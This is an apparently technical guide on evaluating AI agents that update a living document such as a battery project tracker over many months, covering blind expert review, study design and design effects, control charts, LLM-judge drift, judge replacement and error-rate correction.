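### Blind review when nothing resolves

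No later event may ever show whether a rating such as "moderate government support" was right. For such ratings, the evaluator can give two or three experts the evidence record and the month's new documents, but not the agent's new rating. The experts record whether the rating should rise, fall or stay the same, and which ratings they would accept. They shouldn't know which months are null updates. Experts can also anchor on the previous rating, so half of them should work without seeing it.

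If the experts agree that a new subsidy should raise support to "strong", an agent that stays at "moderate" has missed a justified change. If they disagree about the direction, the evaluator should record the case as undecided. The experts can then check the agent's explanation against the documents. An agent that raises the rating because of a minister's speech, and never mentions the subsidy, has reached the right rating for the wrong reason and may get later ratings wrong.

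## Running the study over many updates and checking the graders

An agent may maintain the battery tracker well for one month by luck, or fail because the month was unusually hard. To judge it fairly, evaluators need to test it on many updates across many topics and check how often the graders are wrong.

### A study of 20 topics

A study of moderate size could have this design:

| Element | Choice |
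|---|---|
| Topics | 20, from different fields, half of them fast-moving |
| Main chains | One per topic, with 12 monthly updates from a fixed collection of documents |
| Null updates | Four per chain, at positions the agent can't predict |
| Repeated chains | Two more on each of five topics, from the same start and documents |
| Live chains | One on each of five topics, for 12 months on the open web |

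The main chains contain 240 updates, the repeats 120 and the live chains 60. If each update used 2.5 million tokens, the average for Chen and Bao's long chains with open models, all 420 would use about a billion tokens. Writing 20 document collections and answer keys would probably cost more than the tokens. Chen and colleagues ran the later rounds of Mr Dre on only 75 questions, also because of cost.

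The planted updates can run one after another, so a simulated year takes days to run. Each update should start in a fresh session that gives the agent the simulated date.

Before the first update, the evaluator freezes the agent's model version, instructions and tools, the starting documents, and the judge with its prompt. An outside evaluator can't completely freeze a commercial agent, so the log should record the date and any version identifier. It should also contain every version of the document, every search and page, the failed patches, the token counts and the judge's raw answers.

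The raw answers matter because software has to turn them into verdicts, and it may substitute a default when it can't read an answer. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that having judges debate could change many decisions, but they could not attribute the changes to the debate because they had no record of which verdicts were defaults.

The evaluator also needs a rule for runs that crash. One retry is reasonable. If the retry also fails, last month's document counts as the result, because that is the version a subscriber would still have. Repeating a run until the output looks sensible would hide the failures the study is meant to count.

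Test questions must not affect the chain. In AgingBench, the test of long-running agents, Zhu and colleagues let the agent read its memory but not change it when answering a question. For the tracker, the evaluator should question a copy of the agent, since asking the original "is Elm still going ahead?" could prompt it to fix the document.

### What to compare the agent with

A break rate of 3% is hard to interpret without a baseline. The easiest baseline is the January document, left unchanged all year. Its growing number of stale claims shows how much the world has changed. If the agent's December version has more false claims than the January version, the updates have made the document less accurate.

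In a second comparison, the same model writes a fresh report every month from the same documents. A fresh report can reasonably leave out some of the old claims, so the evaluator should list in advance the facts that every version must contain. For the tracker, these could be each project's capacity and status, the total in operation and the chance of meeting the target. If each fresh report used 3.8 million tokens, Chen and Bao's average, 240 of them would nearly double the cost of the study.

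A human editor is the most informative comparison and the most expensive. The editor receives the same previous version and documents as the agent, with a time limit, and someone else writes the answer key. Even 24 updates at three hours each take 72 hours. That is too few updates to tell whether the editor or the agent is better if they perform similarly, but it shows whether a careful person also misses the stale sentence in the list of risks. If so, the answer key may be too strict, or the task may be hard.

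### Why 240 updates are not 240 separate results

Updates in one chain resemble each other. They share a topic, a starting document and an inherited text, so an error in February can cause another in March. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of updates per chain, and ρ is the within-chain correlation. The correlation is 0 if two updates from the same chain are no more alike than two from different chains, and 1 if they always give the same result. With 12 updates per chain and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so the 240 updates carry about as much information as 240/4.3 = 56 independent ones.

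Suppose 10% of the 240 updates contain a serious error. If the updates were all independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. Since they carry only as much information as 56 independent updates, it is about 8 points.

The same formula helps an evaluator decide how to spend a budget:

| Chains | Updates per chain | Total updates | Equivalent independent updates |
|---|---|---|---|
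| 20 | 12 | 240 | 56 |
| 20 | 24 | 480 | 61 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 | 96 |
| 40 | 12 | 480 | 112 |

Doubling the length of 20 chains adds almost nothing to the precision of an average. However long the chains run, they can't give more precision than 20/0.3 = 67 independent updates would. An evaluator short of money should therefore shorten the chains before dropping topics, but keep them long enough to detect damage that appears late.

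The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and a pilot study should estimate it for each measure. The formula also assumes that all pairs of updates in a chain are equally correlated, although updates from neighbouring months are probably more correlated than those further apart.

The evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by calculating one result per topic, averaging any repeated chains, and comparing two agents topic by topic. To get a margin of error, the evaluator can draw whole topics at random, with replacement, and recalculate the average a few thousand times. Drawing individual updates instead would make the result look more certain than it is.

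### How small losses add up

A break rate of 1% per update sounds harmless. If a weekly tracker loses 1% of its intact claims at each update and never repairs any, the share still untouched after a year is

0.99⁵² = 59%

Of 40 claims, about 24 would remain as they were.

Repairs change this a great deal. If each update damages a share d of the intact claims and repairs a share r of the damaged ones, the intact share eventually settles at

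r / (r + d)

With d at 1% and r at 10%, that is 91%. The evaluator should therefore measure how often the agent repairs its own earlier errors as well as how often it makes new ones.

Damage may also come in bursts, as it did in DELEGATE-52. Suppose each update has a 1 in 20 chance of ruining a fifth of the intact claims and otherwise does no harm. The average loss is again 1% per update, and an average of 59% of the claims again survive 52 updates. Yet 54% of 12-update chains would show no damage, which is another reason to prefer more chains.

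### A changed agent or a harder month

Suppose the company behind the agent replaces its model on 1 May, and the tracker's break rate rises from 3% in April to 6% in May. The new model may be worse, or May's news may have been harder to handle.

If the old model is still available, the evaluator can run it on the same April version and May documents. A result of 5% would suggest that the harder month accounts for two of the three points and the new model for one. Both models need several runs, because chance could easily produce a gap of one point. The two chains should then continue side by side for a few months, since the first update shows only how the new model handles text that the old one wrote. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of control. For each run in which they replace a model, they do an otherwise identical run without the replacement.

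Companies don't always announce changes to their models, and old models become unavailable. The evaluator should therefore keep a fixed set of test items, such as 30 saved updates with their starting versions, documents and answer keys, and run the agent on them every month outside the main chains, so that the news stays the same each time.

Fixed items can include searching if the evaluator also saves web pages for the agent to search. Deep Research Bench (Bosse, 2025), which is separate from DeepResearch Bench, provides such pages for its 89 research tasks. Agents that searched the saved pages did about as well as agents that searched the live web. The items should stay private, or later models may learn the answers in training.

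A change in the judge can look like a change in the agent. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a check using anchors, which are fixed texts that people have already graded. The judge grades the anchors again at regular intervals. The texts and human grades stay the same, so a lasting shift in the gap between judge and humans must come from the judge. The two fixed sets together help locate a change:

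| Judge's grades for the anchors | Agent's results on fixed items | Scores in the main chains | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Worse | The month's news was harder |
| Steady | Worse | Worse | The agent changed |
| Shifted | Any | Any | The judge changed, so re-grade before comparing anything |

### Control charts with limits set in advance

Every score varies a little by chance each month, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to investigate. Factories have long used control charts for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the main types for use with medical AI.

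A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a result falls too far from its average, typically more than three standard deviations. If the break rate on the fixed items averages 3% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the upper limit is 6%. For normally distributed results, an agent whose performance hasn't changed has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm each month, or about 3% over 12 months. Limits of two standard deviations would raise the 12-month chance to 43%. Even with limits of three, charting eight independent measures gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it is better to chart only a few.

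A Shewhart chart is slow to detect a small, lasting change. If the break rate rises to 4.5% and stays there, each month has only a 7% chance of crossing the 6% limit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

where xₜ is this month's result, μ the usual average and k an allowance for chance. With μ at 3%, k at 0.5 points and an alarm at 4 points, a steady 4.5% adds 1 point a month and sets off the alarm in the fourth month.

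The limits depend on baseline results, and 12 results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Running the fixed items 20 or 30 times before the study begins gives a better estimate.

Limits chosen in advance should also account for repeated testing. Li simulated a common practice in which software compares the judge's recent grades with its earlier ones after every new result, using the usual 5% significance level. The software raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because a 5% level is meant for a single test and the software ran hundreds.

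Li's alternative works like a series of bets. Software starts with one unit of play money and bets part of it that the judge has changed, for example by becoming more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks. Li ran ten such bets, covering five grading criteria in two directions, so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%, and the actual rate was 3%.

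With 200 anchors, checked after every fifth item, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many checks, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A small set of anchors is therefore not enough to detect a subtle change. For a monthly tracker, a simpler procedure is to have the judge grade all 200 anchors after each update, and to divide a yearly false-alarm risk of 5% among the 12 tests.

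### How judges miss small errors

Laban and colleagues compared several general scoring methods with the programs built to score damage in DELEGATE-52. GPT-5.4 read about 9,900 pairs of original and edited documents and rated how similar each pair was in meaning, from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the programs' scores. The correlation fell to 0.47 on the harder half of the pairs, where the two documents had similar lengths. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, reached 0.62 on the full set at no cost, while GPT-5.4 cost about $4 per 1,000 ratings.

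GPT-5.4 tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked like the originals. A tracker with one wrong digit also looks almost perfect.

Some of the disagreement may come from weighting. The programs count a recipe's ingredients as 40% of its score and its tips as 20%, and a judge with different priorities would rank documents differently even if it caught every error. But different weights can't explain why the judge scored badly damaged documents so generously. Judges are more useful when they check one claim at a time, and ordinary software should compare the tables.

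Yang, Hou and Yang also found that stronger judges still favour answers because of their position or length, though less than weaker judges do. If the judge compares two versions side by side, the evaluator should show them in both orders. Length is harder to handle, since a tracker that grows every month may get higher grades just for being longer. The evaluator can measure this effect by adding a page of harmless repetition to an old version and checking how much the grade rises. Asking the same judge several times doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

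### Correcting an error rate for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge flags 12% of the tracker's claims as wrong. Some flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed some errors. Two rates describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it passes. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the raw rate mixes the two:

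flagged share = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

where e is the true error rate. Solving for e gives a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for the share of correct answers, rewritten here for the share of errors:

e = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95,

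e = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3%

A sample of 1,000 claims would then contain about 93 errors. The judge flags 75 of them and 45 of the 907 correct claims, for a total of 120 flags.

The correction depends on how accurately the judge's sensitivity and specificity have been estimated. If the judge passed 95% of 200 claims that people had confirmed as correct, its true specificity could easily be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98. The corrected error rate then ranges from 5.6% to 12.8%, before allowing for uncertainty about the sensitivity or the 12% itself.

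The method works badly for rare errors. If only 1% of claims are wrong, the same judge flags 5.75% of them all, and 86% of those flags are false alarms. A judged break rate of 5% could therefore come from an agent that broke nothing. Having a person check every flag solves this. Across 240 updates with 40 claims each, about 550 checks would confirm about 77 errors. Dividing 77 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.80 gives an estimated total of about 96 errors, or 1% of all claims.

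Planted errors are a convenient way to measure a judge's sensitivity, but they can overstate it if they are more obvious than the agent's own mistakes. The sample should therefore also include claims that the judge passed and a person then checked. Sensitivity also varies with the kind of error. A judge may catch nearly every wrong status but miss half of the outdated percentages, so the evaluator should correct the error rate for each kind separately.

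### What can change when a judge is replaced

A new judge isn't simply stricter or more lenient than the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They measured the shift in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, and also compared the top 30% of proposals under each version:

| Replacement | Average shift | Share of the top 30% that changed | Points above the change from re-scoring with the same version |
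|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 |

The new Gemma's average score hardly changed, but it scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than before, so no fixed adjustment could recover the old scores. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so reading a few of them would not have revealed the problem.

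*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar variety in essay scoring. All five version changes it covers altered the judges' severity, and four also altered their agreement scores. Agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors of known quality, which takes about 200 calls:

| Finding | Action |
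|---|---|
| Over half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates sound texts from flawed ones | Don't use the new judge |
| The ranking changes more than it does when one version scores the texts twice | Re-grade everything, or keep the old judge |
| Only the severity changes, and it alters over 10% of pass-or-fail decisions | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

The researchers set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tested them on a change of grader from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 graded 0.45 SD more strictly and changed 12.5% of pass-or-fail decisions. On the larger set of proposals, it graded 0.73 SD more strictly and changed 33% of decisions, which fell to 19% after the scores were adjusted. The anchors showed the correct direction of the shift but underestimated its size, so full re-grading is safer when a pass mark matters.

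### The retirement of DeepResearch Bench's judge

Before Gemini-2.5-Pro's retirement in June 2026, Du and colleagues tested three possible replacements for it as the RACE judge. They used 200 reports that people had already rated, four for each of 50 tasks. GPT-5.5 matched the human preference in 73.0% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 71.0%. People agreed with one another about 69% of the time.

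All three were therefore reasonable replacements. The evidence for choosing GPT-5.5 is weaker, since the gaps amount to five or six of the 300 pairs that four reports per task produce.

Du and colleagues handled most of the transition well. They accepted results from both judges until the end of May, on separate leaderboards, and kept the old grading code. They also planned to re-grade the results from their original study, though other teams had to resubmit their own. But the same release changed how software cleans long reports before grading, so differences between the two leaderboards may not be due to the judge alone. The release also introduced a new judge for FACT, the citation check, and the announcement includes no comparison of that judge's verdicts with human ones.

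Chen and Bao include scores from both the old and new judges in one table. It lists the research system DualGraph at 51.50 under the old judge and their own GPT-5 chain at 51.93 under the new one, and marks the change of judge. If DualGraph gained about a point under the new judge, as three other agents did, it would rank above the GPT-5 chain.

RACE is partly protected against a harsher judge because it grades each report relative to a reference. If the judge marks both down by the same proportion, the grade doesn't change. Citation accuracy and break rates don't have this protection.

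### How to re-grade old versions

An evaluator who has saved the documents can put the whole chain on one scale, even if the old judge is gone:

1. Check the new judge against human verdicts, including planted errors and correct claims.
2. While the old judge is still available, have both grade the same versions. This shows how much of the jump in scores comes from the judge.
3. Re-grade every earlier version with the new judge, using the original instructions, claim lists and saved copies of sources.
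4. Publish the old and new series separately, and calculate trends only within one of them.

If full re-grading is too expensive, re-grading a sample can connect the two series. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed language models, the Gemini judge's labels changed between scoring rounds even though the researchers had changed nothing. They therefore re-scored samples of 150 earlier answers on the same day as the answers they wanted to compare. For the tracker, the sample should include claims from every month and a larger share of the most important ones.

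Using an open-weight model as a second judge reduces the problem, because the evaluator can store the model. It may be weaker than a commercial judge, but if its scores stay level while the main judge's scores jump, a change in the main judge is the likely cause.

### A scorecard that keeps severe errors visible

Severe errors need their own line, with a definition fixed before the first update. For the tracker, a severe error could be a wrong project status, a capacity total that is off by more than 5%, or an unjustified change in the main conclusion. A person should confirm each one. This scorecard has invented results for the 20 main chains:

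| Measure | Agent | Worst chain | Fresh reports | Unchanged document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions with a severe error | 18 of 240 | 7 of 12 | 26 of 240 | 190 of 240 |
| Correct revision rate | 84% | 58% | 81% | 0% |
| Break rate | 1.5% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| Citation faithfulness | 90% | 74% | 88% | 71% |
| Wrong numbers | 1.1% | 4% | 1.6% | 9% |
| Null updates in which a judgment changed | 6 of 80 | 3 of 4 | 31 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

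The table has a column for the worst chain because a good average can hide a bad document. Only 7.5% of the agent's versions had severe errors, but one of the 20 documents was seriously wrong for more than half the year. Below the table, the evaluator should list every severe error with the sentence that contains it, the version that introduced it and the number of updates it lasted.

Even if none of the 240 versions had contained a severe error, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent updates, which here is 56.

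There are reasons to combine the measures into one score. A buyer choosing among ten agents needs to rank them, and a developer tuning an agent automatically needs a single number to improve.

But any average lets many small successes make up for a serious failure. Suppose one agent scores 90 on each of four measures, and another scores 84 on correct revision and 96 on the other three. The second has the higher average, 93 against 90, even if its missed revisions include Elm's cancellation. The weights are also a matter of opinion, since an investor may care most about the opening dates and a journalist about the citations.

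A better way to rank agents is to set a maximum rate of severe errors, exclude every agent that exceeds it, and order the rest by one measure chosen in advance. For the tracker, that measure would be the correct revision rate, with a limit on the break rate so that an agent can't rank first by rewriting everything.
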